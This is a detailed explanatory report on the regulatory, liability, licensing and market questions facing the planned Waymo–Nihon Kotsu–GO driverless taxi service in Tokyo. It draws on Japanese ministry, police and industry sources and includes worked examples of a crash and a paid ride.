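The target looks optimistic for a new robotaxi. In the same month, MLIT's guide for applicants gave three months to a year for the vehicle approval alone. Most of the planned time savings also depend on officials having seen something similar before, so they help a town that orders the same shuttle as its neighbour much more than they help the first Waymo, in the busiest traffic in the country. The 2026 roadmap includes further work on the procedures but gives no figure for how long reviews now take.

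If the Tokyo service opens on 31 December 2027 and the steps after vehicle approval take 52 days, as in Eiheiji, MLIT would have to approve the car by roughly 9 November 2027. If its review took three months, the application would have to arrive by about 9 August 2027. If it took a year, the deadline was about 9 November 2026, which has already passed.

The Tokyo commission could easily need longer than the one in Fukui, which would push these dates earlier. But applicants discuss their evidence with MLIT before applying formally, so a well-prepared company may get through the official stage quickly. Waymo can also submit its American safety record, and most Japanese towns have nothing comparable.

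### The government's targets

The government aimed to have driverless services in about 50 places by around fiscal 2025 and at least 100 by fiscal 2027. (The Japanese fiscal year begins in April.) The chair of the National Public Safety Commission reported that police had approved seven specified automated operations by early 2025. By May 2026 the total was 12, including two in Shiojiri. If only Level 4 permits count, that was less than a quarter of the 50-place target.

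Far more places have run tests with a person on board. Over 60 such trials and other demonstrations took place in fiscal 2025, but デジタル社会推進会議 acknowledges that most were short or covered a small area. Officials also interviewed the 13 regions that the government chose in March 2026 for concentrated support. In many of them, people still had to take over at station forecourts, at right turns, and around parked cars and cyclists, all of which are common in central Tokyo.

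The government's dates for robotaxis have also slipped. In June 2024 it aimed to have them operating commercially by fiscal 2026, according to 時事通信's *自動運転導入へ工程表 26年度までにロボタクシー実現* (2024). An undated MLIT roadmap for robotaxis also gave 2026. By January 2026, the expected date in the cabinet's transport plan was fiscal 2027. That year runs until March 2028, so a service could open up to three months after the end of Waymo's target year and still meet the government's date.

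The cabinet also set a goal of 10,000 automated service vehicles by fiscal 2030, which デジタル庁's *モビリティ･ロードマップ2026の概要* (2026) repeats as a headline target. A hundred Waymo vehicles would be 1% of that goal, but probably more than the total number of driverless vehicles covered by all earlier permits.

This gives officials a reason to want the Tokyo application to succeed, but they also have a reason for caution. In the 2026 roadmap, they warn that if foreign companies lead in automated driving, Japan could face more cyberattacks through vehicles and lose control of important data. Using a Toyota-built car may soften this objection to Waymo, but the software would still be American. None of the commission's five tests mentions where the technology comes from, so this concern is more likely to affect subsidies and cybersecurity rules than the permit itself.

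### Whether anyone has applied

As of early December 2026, there is no public report that Waymo, Nihon Kotsu, GO or Toyota has applied for either approval for a driverless car in Tokyo. In March, 国土交通省 (2026) listed Waymo's driverless service in seven Tokyo wards as planned. None of the 12 permits granted by May covered those wards. The only Tokyo permit was for a shuttle that travels about 800 metres at up to 10 km/h inside a development near Haneda Airport.

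The lack of public announcements is stronger evidence that Waymo has no permit than that it has not applied for one. A commission has to give public notice when it grants a permit, so a Waymo permit would be very hard to miss, but an application could be under review without the public knowing. The companies are almost certainly talking to officials already, because MLIT expects applicants to consult it before they apply.

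## Remote supervision and responsibility after a crash

A driverless taxi in Japan needs a person to supervise it. The Road Traffic Act gives this job to the specified automated operation supervisor (特定自動運行主任者), who either rides in the car or works in a monitoring room. Putting a supervisor in every car would save no labour, so a robotaxi company will want its supervisors in a monitoring room. In that case, it must also appoint an on-site responder (現場措置業務実施者), who goes to the car after a crash.

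### What the supervisor and the responder must do

The supervisor does not drive. The duties are described in the Kagoshima police's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), a notice explaining the national rules to officers in one prefecture. While the car is moving, a supervisor in a monitoring room must check that the monitoring equipment works. If the equipment fails, the supervisor must end the automated operation at once, and the car stops.

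Operation can also end for other reasons, such as rain too heavy for the sensors. The supervisor then has to find out whether the stopped car is causing a problem. A police officer may be directing it, an ambulance may be trying to get past, or the car may be on a level crossing. If so, the supervisor must deal with it, for example by sending someone to move the car.

After a crash, the duties depend on where the supervisor is.

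| | Supervisor in the car | Supervisor in a monitoring room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injured people | Supervisor helps them | Supervisor calls the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances |
| Danger on the road | Supervisor deals with it | On-site responder deals with it |
| Report to the police | Supervisor | Supervisor |

When a robotaxi is supervised remotely, nobody at the scene of a crash has a clear legal duty to give first aid. The responder's duty covers danger on the road, such as wreckage in a lane. The public safety commission can require the operator to ask people in the car to help, so the operator might ask a tourist over the car's speaker to look after an injured stranger. It would still be sensible for operators to train responders in first aid.

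Supervisors don't need a driving licence unless they will also drive the car. They must be able to use the equipment, and people who have lost sight in both eyes or hearing in both ears cannot do the job. The law sets no qualifications for responders, but the police check that they can do the work.

Taxi law adds a safety attendant (特定自動運行保安員), who looks after passengers. The supervisor can also do this job, according to *レベル４の自動運転移動サービスにおける乗務員乗車型と遠隔監視型について* (2023) by 加藤, a researcher at AIST.

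### The monitoring room and the number of cars

The monitoring equipment must constantly receive clear video from all around the car and inside it, along with sound and the car's position. It must let the supervisor talk to people inside and outside the car, and warn the supervisor if the signal drops out, lags badly or deteriorates. It must also record what it receives and be protected against hacking.

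Video from each car has to arrive continuously, but the Kagoshima police explain that it doesn't always need to be on a screen. This makes it much easier for one person to supervise many cars. Because the video can't be interrupted, every car needs a good mobile connection throughout its journey. Several Japanese trials have had trouble with weak signals, according to デジタル社会推進会議.

The police notice sets no limit on how many cars one person can supervise. The government wants each supervisor to handle several vehicles and eventually dozens. At Eiheiji, one person supervised three carts. Robotaxis would need a permit that lets one person supervise cars on different routes, and as of August 2023, 加藤 knew of no such permit.

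Assigning many cars to each supervisor works well only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose three people supervise 100 taxis in Tokyo and an earthquake stops them all. If it takes two minutes to check each car, the last car waits more than an hour. The commission would have good reason to ask how many extra people the operator could call in.

### Monitoring, advice and remote driving

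Suppose a parked delivery van blocks a narrow street in Shibuya. Someone who is only monitoring can see that the taxi is stuck and send help. Someone giving advice can tell the taxi that the van is parked and suggest passing on the right, but the taxi still drives itself and can wait if a cyclist is coming. A remote driver steers the taxi around the van.

The law treats a remote driver as the driver of the empty car, as it does in remotely supervised tests. This includes anyone whose job is to take the controls when necessary, even if they have not yet had to. An operator that wants to drive its stopped taxis remotely may need a road-use permit as well as its operating permit.

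The Act is harder to apply to remote advice, because it is mostly written for Level 4 cars that either handle a situation themselves or stop. In fiscal 2025 the police studied remote support (遠隔支援), in which a person gives a stuck car information or advice so that it can continue driving itself. The Digital Society Promotion Council (デジタル社会推進会議) reported in July 2026 that the police had settled on a general approach, but its roadmap does not list the conditions for remote support. Those conditions matter a great deal for Waymo in Tokyo, because it depends on this kind of help.

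### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo described its American system in a letter to Senator Ed Markey (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Its remote assistance agents do not watch cars continuously. A car sends a question when it encounters an ambiguous situation, an agent answers within seconds, and the car can reject the answer. Waymo says the car resolves most questions itself before the agent replies.

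Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half were in the United States and half in the Philippines. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for an overseas centre. At 30 km/h, a car travels about four metres during the 500-millisecond round trip to an overseas centre. This delay is a serious problem for remote driving, but a much smaller one for advice that the car checks before acting.

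More experienced staff, all in the United States, form the Event Response Team. They handle collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. They also have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h). Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

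| Waymo's American staff | Closest Japanese role |
| --- | --- |
| Agents who answer the car's questions | Remote support, with no role of its own in the Act |
| Event Response Team | Supervisor |
| Towing crews | Partly the on-site responder |
| Staff using the 2 mph tool | Possibly a remote driver |

The Event Response Team's role only roughly matches that of a Japanese supervisor, who also has to keep checking the monitoring link. In practice, supervisors for Tokyo would have to work in Japan, because they need to reach the nearest fire station, talk to bystanders in Japanese and let the police inspect the monitoring room. Agents abroad might still give advice if the police accept the arrangement.

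Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the American autonomous vehicle industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" and described a patchwork of safety practices. Markey is also concerned about safety, security and privacy when remote staff are overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The criticism that Waymo is secretive is partly fair. The company gave a detailed account of its staffing and training, and had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025. But when Markey asked how often its cars request help, Waymo gave no figure, saying the raw number was not material. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether one agent for 43 cars is enough.

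### A crash in Shibuya

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger is travelling down a side street in Shibuya on a wet evening. A cyclist swerves off the pavement to avoid pedestrians. The taxi brakes but hits her, breaking her leg. The supervisor is in a monitoring room across the city.

The car detects the collision and alerts the staff. In America, Waymo designs this alert to arrive in about 100 milliseconds and the car to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. Pulling over can be dangerous if someone is under the car. In October 2023, a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. In Shibuya, the taxi should stay put until the system or a person has located the cyclist.

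The supervisor looks at the video, talks to the cyclist and the passenger through the car's speakers, calls the fire service for an ambulance, and sends the on-site responder. The supervisor also tells the police when and where the crash happened, how many people it injured and how badly, what it damaged, and what the staff have done so far.

The responder travels from a nearby base, moves debris and makes the road safe. The law sets no deadline for getting there, and the ambulance may well arrive first. Until the ambulance arrives, the cyclist depends on the passenger and bystanders for help.

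The police investigate the crash and collect the recordings. If the manufacturer has encrypted the car's record of when the system was driving, the police can require the manufacturer to make the data readable, according to City-Yuwa Partners. If the taxi's behaviour seems to have caused the crash, the local police chief should suspend the permit for up to 30 days. The chief could not suspend it if, for example, a human driver had run into the back of the taxi at a red light.

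The taxi company reports the crash to MLIT. Japanese taxi companies must already report crashes that cause serious injuries, including a broken leg, within 30 days. The Kagoshima police recommend that operators stop their driverless service after a crash until they know the cause and have taken steps to prevent another.

### Who pays the cyclist

The cyclist does not have to prove that anyone drove badly. Under Japan's law on compensation for car accidents, the party that controls and benefits from the use of a vehicle is liable for deaths and injuries. The law calls this party the *unkō kyōyōsha* (運行供用者), or vehicle operator. It can escape liability only by proving three things:

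1. It and the driver took proper care.
2. The victim or another person was at fault.
3. The car had no defect or malfunction.

Proving all three is so hard that lawyers describe the liability as nearly strict. The third may be harder still for a car with an AI driver, because the company would have to show that nothing was wrong with the system when even its engineers can struggle to explain its decisions.

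MLIT's working group on automated driving (2025) concluded in its interim report, *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ*, that a taxi company remains the vehicle operator even if it hires another company to run the driverless cars. The contractor normally is not one, because its position is similar to that of a driver working for the taxi company. The passenger is not a vehicle operator either, and so can claim compensation.

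The taxi company also has to supervise the contractor. If the contractor forgets to install a map update, the taxi company cannot claim to have taken proper care. The working group also expects cars to cope safely with wrong outside data or a lost connection, and a car that fails to do so could count as defective.

Suppose the cyclist's injuries cost her ¥5 million, she has no lasting disability, and a court finds her 20% responsible. She should receive ¥4 million. Compulsory insurance pays up to ¥1.2 million for such injuries, leaving the taxi company or its voluntary insurer to pay the other ¥2.8 million. For a death, the compulsory limit is ¥30 million.

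The near-strict liability covers only harm to people, so to recover the cost of her bicycle, she would have to show that someone was negligent or that a product was defective.

Under product liability, an injured person can claim from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but must prove that a defect caused the harm. The taxi company or its insurer is more likely to bring this claim, to recover the compensation it has paid. The most obvious defendants would be Toyota for the car and Waymo for its hardware. Software complicates the claim because the Product Liability Act covers physical goods. A car containing faulty software can be defective, but the defect must have existed when the manufacturer delivered the car. If Waymo introduced the fault in a later wireless update, Toyota could argue that the car had no defect when it left the Takaoka factory.

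In 2018, a government study group decided to keep the vehicle operator liable while automated and ordinary cars share the roads, and to look for better ways for insurers to recover money from manufacturers. This makes sense for an injured cyclist, who is compensated before the companies resolve their dispute over the software.

### Criminal liability when nobody was driving

If a Nihon Kotsu crew member had been at the wheel supervising the system, that person would legally have been the driver. Prosecutors could consider a charge of negligent driving causing injury, which carries up to seven years in prison. The same would apply to a remote driver.

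If a car had no driver, prosecutors would turn to professional negligence under Article 211 of the Penal Code, which carries up to five years in prison. They could charge a supervisor, a manager or an engineer, but only if that person's failure to take necessary care led to the injury. Only individuals can be convicted of this crime, so neither Waymo nor the taxi company could be.

In the Shibuya case, the supervisor would probably not be guilty merely for failing to see the cyclist, since nobody expects the supervisor to watch every car all the time. The supervisor would be in a much worse position if they had ignored an alert. An engineer who knew that the system often missed cyclists leaving the pavement and did nothing about it could also be at risk of punishment. If nobody could reasonably have known about the fault, there may be nobody to punish.

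There may also be nobody to punish for a traffic offence. A driverless taxi can break the speed limit because the limit applies to vehicles, but the Kagoshima police accept that there may be no offender if a programming error caused the violation. The authorities can still act against the permit.

### The argument over who is the driver

Because Parliament decided that specified automated operation is not "driving", some traffic rules do not apply to driverless taxis. Japan's penalty for abandoned parked cars does not cover them, because the law defines an abandoned car as one that its driver has left. The ban on unnecessary sudden braking also applies only to drivers, although a taxi that often braked that way would probably fail MLIT's safety standards.

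Some legal scholars think this approach avoids the main question. In their view, running a Level 4 car is still a kind of driving, and the law should identify who is doing it. One candidate is the supervisor, who is closest to a human driver but does not steer. Another is the company, which chooses where and when the car runs. A third is the developer, which determines how the car behaves but may be on another continent and know nothing about the trip.

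The case for naming a driver is that it would show more clearly who must answer for the car's behaviour. But no single candidate does everything a driver used to do, and calling a supervisor the driver could mean punishing someone who had no chance to prevent the crash. Whether anyone is named as the driver makes little difference to the cyclist's compensation. It matters much more in criminal law, and for private Level 4 cars, whose owners have no monitoring room.

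Britain, where Toyota and Waymo also plan to use the bZ4X, has come closer to specifying who is responsible. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car drives, and the government can fine that company.

Scholars also disagree about how to judge negligence. One proposal uses the Hand formula, named after an American judge, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a software fix costs ¥50 million and would prevent a crash with losses of ¥300 million. Leaving out the fix would be negligent if the chance of that crash were 20%, because the expected loss would be ¥60 million, but not if the chance were 1%, because the expected loss would be ¥3 million. The formula would give engineers a clearer standard, but courts would not have to follow it, and it requires putting a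 price on a human life and estimating a probability that may be unknown before the crash.

Other scholars propose shifting criminal penalties from individual engineers to companies, and treating a company more leniently if it hands over its data and fixes the fault. This could encourage openness, though a rich company might treat a fine as a business expense. None of these proposals had become law by July 2026, when the Digital Society Promotion Council (デジタル社会推進会議) said the government would keep reviewing who should be responsible.

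### Who investigates the cause

After a crash, the police look for evidence of a crime, which gives engineers a reason to say as little as possible, even though investigators need them to talk to learn how to prevent the next one. Japan separates criminal and safety investigations for aircraft, trains and ships, where the Japan Transport Safety Board investigates causes without assigning blame.

Crashes involving automated cars are investigated by a committee at ITARDA, a foundation that studies traffic accidents. The committee has no legal power to make anyone cooperate. By May 2025 it had completed one investigation, and MLIT's working group reported that the committee had been unable to interview some of those involved, including victims, as fully as it needed to.

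The working group proposed that the Safety Board, which can demand reports and evidence, investigate deaths, serious injuries and crashes that could easily have caused them, such as a car overturning or catching fire. The Board would also examine some incidents without a crash, such as a driverless car running a red light. A minor injury such as a grazed knee would not be enough, but the Shibuya crash would probably qualify because of the broken leg.

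If a Waymo vehicle crashes, the hardest part of the investigation could be getting answers from engineers in California. The working group suggested approaching a foreign company's engineers through its Japanese partners. That might work for obtaining documents, but a Tokyo taxi company cannot explain why a neural network failed to predict that a cyclist would swerve.

In March 2026, the Japan Transport Safety Board (2026) announced a study of how to investigate these crashes. The contractor would interview manufacturers and foreign investigators and draft a manual. In July, the government was still working on the Board's new role and possible legislation. If a robotaxi crashes before that work is finished, the police will have full powers to conduct a criminal investigation, but safety investigators will still have to rely on voluntary cooperation.

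## Taxi licences and the roles of Nihon Kotsu and GO

A permit from the public safety commission lets a company run a car with no driver, but not charge passengers. Charging requires a licence under the Road Transportation Act (道路運送法), which MLIT administers. Nihon Kotsu, which has run taxis in Tokyo for almost a century, has this licence. Waymo is not known to have one in Japan, which largely explains why it partnered with a taxi company.

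### Free rides and paid rides

Taxis and buses that carry paying passengers in Japan have green number plates. An operator that charges nothing needs neither the plates nor the business licence. Examples in MLIT's deployment guide show that several of Japan's first Level 4 services avoided both requirements by not charging passengers.

| Service | Fare | Legal basis for carrying passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
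| Haneda Innovation City, Tokyo | Free | None needed |
| Kamishihoro, Hokkaido | Free | None needed |
| Shiojiri, Nagano (early 2025) | Free | None needed |
| Eiheiji, Fukui | Paid | Scheme for local governments and non-profits using private vehicles |
| Matsuyama, Ehime | ¥230 | Bus business licence |

The closest precedent for Tokyo is in Matsuyama, where a local bus company has run a Level 4 bus since December 2024. The bus makes about 60 round trips a day over about 800 metres between a railway station and a ferry port, with a supervisor on board. The service was the first in Japan to combine driverless operation with an ordinary bus business. 石井 calls commercial Level 4 service a first for Japan, which would be true of taxis but not of buses.

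The taxi licence and the driverless operating permit also cover different areas. A taxi company may take a passenger anywhere as long as the trip starts or ends in its business area, so a Nihon Kotsu driver can go from Shibuya to Yokohama. A driverless car with the same green plates would have to stay on the streets covered by its operating permit.

### Who may hold a taxi licence

MLIT licenses taxi companies and, for one-car businesses, experienced drivers. A company must show that its plan is safe and suitable, with proper offices and garages, and that it has the money and staff to carry it out. Applicants who have recently lost a licence or served a prison sentence are ineligible.

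None of this excludes a technology company, so Waymo could in principle apply for its own licence. It would need garages, certified managers and room within Tokyo's limits on taxi numbers. It cannot run its own taxi business under Nihon Kotsu's name, because the Act forbids licence holders to lend their names. For Waymo to do part of a taxi company's job, the two companies need a legal way to share the work.

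### Fleet sizes and fares in Tokyo

Japan lifted its limits on taxi numbers in 2002, and in many cities companies added cars faster than demand grew. A special law of 2009, which Parliament tightened in 2013, lets MLIT restrict numbers where it finds too many taxis. In a specified area (特定地域), nobody may enter the market or add cars. In a quasi-specified area (準特定地域), new companies may enter, but a company needs approval to add cars. Elsewhere, a company only has to notify the ministry when it adds cars.

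Tokyo's 23 wards form one business area with the neighbouring cities of Musashino and Mitaka. MLIT put this area in the milder category in 2014. Designations last for fixed terms, so the rule for 2027 depends on whether MLIT keeps renewing Tokyo's designation.

A hundred robotaxis might not raise the total number of taxis, because Nihon Kotsu could take a hundred ordinary taxis off the road, starting with any it can't find drivers for, and give their places to the robotaxis. The companies have not said whether the robotaxis would be additions or replacements. If they are additions and the area is still restricted, the companies will need one more approval.

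The same law covers fares. In restricted areas, MLIT publishes a minimum and maximum fare, based on the costs of efficiently run companies plus a reasonable profit, and each company files a fare within that range. Because of the minimum, a robotaxi operator could not halve its fares to pass on everything it saved in drivers' wages. 石井 expects fares to stay the same, which is roughly what the law would produce anyway.

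MLIT has been loosening taxi regulation in other ways. A draft summary from its transport policy council, *交通政策審議会陸上交通分科会自動車部会 中間とりまとめ（案） 概要*, lists faster fare revisions and easier requirements for offices. These measures responded to a taxi shortage after the pandemic, but would also benefit a robotaxi business.

### What drivers and operations managers normally do

A taxi driver in Japan needs a class 2 licence, the kind for carrying paying passengers, and must accept any passenger unless there is a legal reason to refuse. Until April 2024 drivers in cities such as Tokyo also had to pass a geography test. MLIT abolished it, along with the minimum length of initial training.

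Each taxi office has a certified operations manager (運行管理者), who plans shifts and can stop a tired or ill driver from going out. The manager or an assistant holds a roll call with each driver before and after work that includes an alcohol check. The law also requires taxi companies to give drivers a medical examination when they join and at regular intervals, as the taxi industry's handbook *taxi today 2026* (2026) explains.

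In principle the roll call is face to face. In April 2025, *事業者間遠隔点呼を実施する自動車運送事業者における輸送の安全に関する業務の管理の受委託等について* (MLIT, 2025) set out how one transport company could hold it remotely for another. Even this requires permission under Article 35 of the Act, which governs any handover of a transport business's management. Robotaxis depend on the same article for a much larger handover.

### The rules for a taxi with no driver

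In March 2023, a month before Level 4 became legal, MLIT amended the regulations under the Act. According to the ministry's working group, it started from two principles, that passengers must be as safe as they would be with a driver and that the transport company stays responsible however it organises the work. The automated system takes over the driving, and the safety attendant handles the rest of the driver's job.

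A driverless taxi company still needs operations managers, but the usual formula for how many suits it poorly. Each office needs one manager for up to 39 cars and another for every 40 after that, so 100 taxis would require three managers at one office, or four if split equally between two. Much of a manager's work concerns drivers' hours and health, so a driverless fleet should need less of that work.

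How much less depends on the system, and the working group did not set a new number of managers. For now, MLIT will judge each application separately. The transport research institute JTTRI (2025) published ministry slides from that June with the same policy. This is sensible while nobody has run a hundred driverless taxis in Japan, but it means Nihon Kotsu cannot look up how many managers it will need.

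### Handing the driving to a technology company

A licensed taxi company may contract out the running of its driverless cars to a company with no taxi licence. MLIT's robotaxi roadmap had proposed this for firms with expertise in automated driving, provided they worked with a taxi company. The current rules appear to be in a notice that MLIT issued on 31 March 2025, *特定自動運行旅客運送の管理の受委託について*. Before then, MLIT had published no criteria for approving such contracts.

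The contractor must hold the public safety commission's permit for driverless operation, or be named in the permit holder's operating plan. The contractor must also be able to run the cars as safely as a transport company would. If Waymo were the contractor and Nihon Kotsu the taxi company, the two would agree on the operating plan and manuals beforehand, and Waymo would report to Nihon Kotsu every day. Nihon Kotsu would hold the roll call for the safety attendants, even if they worked for Waymo.

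If a taxi broke down with a passenger inside, Waymo would have to contact Nihon Kotsu while calling the police or fire service, and the two companies would decide together how to continue the journey. Waymo would also have to obey urgent safety instructions from Nihon Kotsu, which is accountable to the passenger. Those instructions could include an order to stop using Waymo's software.

Nihon Kotsu would owe the passenger any compensation due under the contract of carriage, and could recover money from Waymo if Waymo was at fault. The contract between the two companies would also have to make them jointly liable for crashes in which both owed damages, so an injured cyclist, for example, could claim the full amount from either one.

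MLIT can suspend or revoke the permission to delegate, order taxis off the road, or suspend or revoke the taxi licence. In an extreme case, Nihon Kotsu could lose the right to run its ordinary taxis because of a contractor's mistakes.

A taxi company can also outsource routine tasks (定型業務) without Article 35 permission. The old guidance gave opening doors and the first response to a crash as examples, but was vague about what else qualified. Under the working group's approach, a task can count as routine if the companies have agreed in advance what the contractor will decide and do. Following a rule to send a responder when a car has been stuck for five minutes could qualify, but deciding whether to keep the fleet running in a kind of storm the manual doesn't mention could not. The taxi company must keep some tasks regardless of what the contract says.

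| Arrangement | Taxi licence | Driverless operating permit | Article 35 permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nihon Kotsu runs the cars itself | Nihon Kotsu | Nihon Kotsu | Not needed |
| Contractor does routine tasks | Nihon Kotsu | Contractor | Not needed |
| Contractor manages the driverless cars | Nihon Kotsu | Contractor | Needed |

The table assumes that Nihon Kotsu is the taxi company in Tokyo, which is very likely but which the partners have not spelled out.

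### What the three companies agreed in September 2026

Keitai Watch reported that the three companies have formally agreed to prepare a service, with a target of 2027. Passengers will be able to book 24 hours a day in either the GO app or the Waymo app.

The service will grow gradually from an initial fleet to around 100 cars across "key Tokyo neighborhoods". The companies did not give the initial fleet's size, name the neighbourhoods or say how long the growth would take.

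Waymo made the date conditional on regulatory approval and on completed validation of the technology and joint operations. Even with every permit, the partners could delay the opening if, for example, their staff took too long to reach stopped cars in a drill.

GO's president, Hiroshi Nakajima, said "we are launching as a full commercial service". If he meant that passengers will pay from the first day, the partners can't start with free rides and no business licence, as the Haneda shuttle did. They could still offer free rides to invited guests before the launch.

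### Who does what

According to 青山, the three companies have drawn clear lines between their responsibilities.

| Company | Work |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo | Automated driving technology, operating infrastructure and fleet-management system |
| Nihon Kotsu | Day-to-day operations and dispatch, depots and local customer support |
| GO | Links with taxi operators and overall design of the service |

Waymo's announcement is less detailed but consistent with this. It describes Waymo as providing the technology, GO the platform and its reach among riders, and Nihon Kotsu the taxi operations. Toyota will build the bZ4X but has no announced role in running the taxis.

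Besides supplying a licence, Nihon Kotsu has the much larger job of charging the cars, cleaning them between passengers, inspecting them and collecting them when they break down. GO's links with taxi operators suggest that other companies could join later. They may hesitate because Ichiro Kawanabe is both GO's chairman and a director of Nihon Kotsu, and they might worry that the app would favour Nihon Kotsu's cars. Publishing the app's rules for assigning rides would help reassure them.

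The companies have not said who will hold the driverless operating permit. Waymo wrote only that "our partnership" was working with ministries to secure the necessary permits and licences. Day-to-day operations could well include the monitoring room, in which case Nihon Kotsu would be the natural applicant, and having it hold the permit would avoid the need for Article 35 permission. However, Waymo already has the staff and tools to supervise driverless cars and may not want to leave that work to a partner. Nihon Kotsu seems slightly more likely to hold the permit, but this is an inference, and a permit application would be better evidence.

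Ownership of the cars is also undisclosed. A taxi company must have the legal right to use its cars but doesn't have to own them, so Waymo or a finance company could buy the cars and lease them to Nihon Kotsu. Nihon Kotsu has managed and serviced Waymo's Jaguars under a similar arrangement during the tests.

The partners also have not published how they will divide the revenue. The choice matters most when business is slow. If Nihon Kotsu paid Waymo a fixed fee for every kilometre, it would lose money whenever the cars drove around empty. If it instead paid Waymo a share of each fare, Waymo would bear part of that loss and have more reason to send the cars where passengers are. Waymo could also take most of the revenue and pay Nihon Kotsu for its services, as a hotel owner might pay a management company.

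### Why keep the taxi company in the middle

*택시업계 "자율주행 택시도 기존 면허 기반으로" 공론화* (정유림, 2026) reported on a debate in Seoul in December about whether Korea should do the same. Hwang Sun-cheon, a researcher at the University of Seoul, contrasted the American and Japanese models. In the United States, Waymo runs its cars with state permits, buys no taxi licences and pays partners to look after the vehicles. In Japan, the taxi company holds the licence and is responsible for the passengers.

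The Japanese model appeals to passengers because they deal with one company, which MLIT already knows how to inspect and punish. It also gives taxi companies a share of a business that might otherwise replace them. According to *taxi today 2026*, Japan's taxi federation wants taxi companies to remain responsible for safety and to keep it at least at today's level. That position protects both passengers and the federation's members. The federation attended the working group as an observer.

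Kim Nam-gyun, a Korean transport official, said at the debate that using existing licences takes advantage of taxi companies' garages and other facilities, but can keep newcomers out and raise technology companies' costs. This objection is stronger in Tokyo, where taxi numbers are limited, because a robotaxi company that fell out with its partner would have to find another licence holder or try to enter a restricted market.

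The model also does little for drivers. In Hwang's survey of the Korean industry, 77% of taxi companies welcomed robotaxis, mostly because they hoped to save on wages and recruitment, while 54% of drivers opposed them. Japanese drivers may feel differently, but they too work under licences held by their employers.

### A ride from Ginza to Toyosu

Suppose a woman in Ginza wants a ride to Toyosu, four kilometres away, at three o'clock on a weekday afternoon after the service opens. The companies have not described a ride in this much detail, so several steps in this example are inferences from taxi law and their division of work.

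The GO app offers both ordinary taxis and Waymo's cars. Before offering a robotaxi, the system has to check that the whole trip is on permitted streets and that the weather is within the limits. If heavy rain is on the way, GO can send a taxi with a driver, but the Waymo app may have no alternative to offer.

Under the fares that took effect in Tokyo in November 2022, a standard taxi costs ¥500 for the first 1.096 kilometres and ¥100 for each further 255 metres or part of it. Her remaining 2.904 kilometres add 12 of these ¥100 charges, so the distance charge is ¥1,700. MLIT may well have revised the rates by the time she travels.

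A meter also charges ¥100 for every 95 seconds the taxi moves at 10 km/h or less, so five minutes behind a delivery van would add about ¥300. A passenger might reasonably resent paying for a robotaxi to wait, especially if a human driver would have squeezed past. Since 2019, Japanese taxi companies have been able to fix the fare in the app before the trip. This would suit a robotaxi much better, because the company would then pay for the delay.

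Even if robotaxis charge the normal taxi fare, as promised, a ride could cost more than a taxi hailed in the street because the passenger may also pay an app fee. App fees currently come under the Travel Agency Act, outside MLIT's control of taxi fares. Passengers can avoid the fee by hailing an ordinary taxi, but the working group expects robotaxi passengers to need an app because there is no driver to take payment. It wants MLIT to examine whether taxi fare rules should cover fees that passengers can't easily tell apart from the fare.

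She accepts, and Waymo's fleet system assigns a car that Nihon Kotsu's depot staff have charged and cleaned. The safety attendant has already been through roll call. The car stops at a legal stopping place, perhaps a short walk from her door, and she gets in.

If a tyre goes flat during a trip, the car stops and someone in the monitoring room speaks to the passenger over the intercom. Nihon Kotsu still has a duty to the person as its passenger, so it sends another taxi, probably one with a driver because that is the quickest. If the passenger leaves something in the first car, there is no driver to notice it, so the passenger contacts customer support and the depot staff look for it when the car comes in.

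When a passenger books through the GO app, GO charges the passenger's card and receives the app fee. The fare counts as Nihon Kotsu's revenue if Nihon Kotsu is the licensed carrier, and Waymo receives its share under its contract with the other two companies. The same taxi fare rules apply to rides booked in the Waymo app, so Waymo cannot raise prices on busy evenings, as it does in America, unless MLIT has approved that kind of fare.

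## The taxi market the service would enter

Tokyo's shortage of taxi drivers is now mostly limited to certain hours. Japan lost a large share of its taxi drivers during the pandemic, but Tokyo has since made up more than half of its loss. The shortage is the usual argument for driverless taxis in the city, and Teeling (2026), in *Tokyo is set to become the first Japanese city with self-driving taxis*, presents the Waymo service as a response to it.

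### Taxis and drivers since 2019

Central Tokyo (the 23 wards plus Musashino and Mitaka) had 35,301 taxis in March 2026, according to the Tokyo taxi association's annual report, *事業報告 令和7年度* (2026). Companies ran 26,747 of them, and owner-drivers ran the other 8,554. Japan had 192,413 taxis a year earlier, so central Tokyo has nearly one in five of the country's taxis.

The association's yearbook, *東京のタクシー2026* (2026), allows a comparison with the last fiscal year before the pandemic took hold. The table's figures for trips, usage and takings cover only company taxis.

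| Central Tokyo | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company taxis | 27,464 | 26,747 | −3% |
| Registered company drivers | 70,679 | 66,733 | −6% |
| Owner-drivers | 11,517 | 8,584 | −25% |
| Trips | 193 million | 162 million | −16% |
| Share of taxis in use on an average day | 74.3% | 69.6% | −4.7 points |
| Takings per taxi in use, per day | ¥51,284 | ¥62,731 | +22% |

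The number of registered company drivers in Tokyo fell to a low of 61,069 in March 2023 and has since risen by 9%. The number of owner-drivers is still falling. Their average age was 63.9 in December 2025, compared with 55.6 for working company drivers, according to *センターニュース No.661* (2026), the newsletter of 東京タクシーセンター, which registers Tokyo's drivers. The newsletter also shows that only 54,663 of the 66,746 registered company drivers then held the card they need to work. That is still about two drivers for every company taxi.

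Driver numbers have recovered less in the rest of Japan. Nippon.com's *Japan's Taxi Industry Suffering from a Lack of Drivers* put the national total at 230,000 drivers in August 2023, about 20% below March 2019. By September 2025, taxi companies had about 87% as many drivers as in March 2020, according to the national taxi federation's handbook, *taxi today in Japan 2026*. In Aomori, in the far north, the figure was 76% in July 2024, and the average driver was 65.5 years old (MLIT figures).

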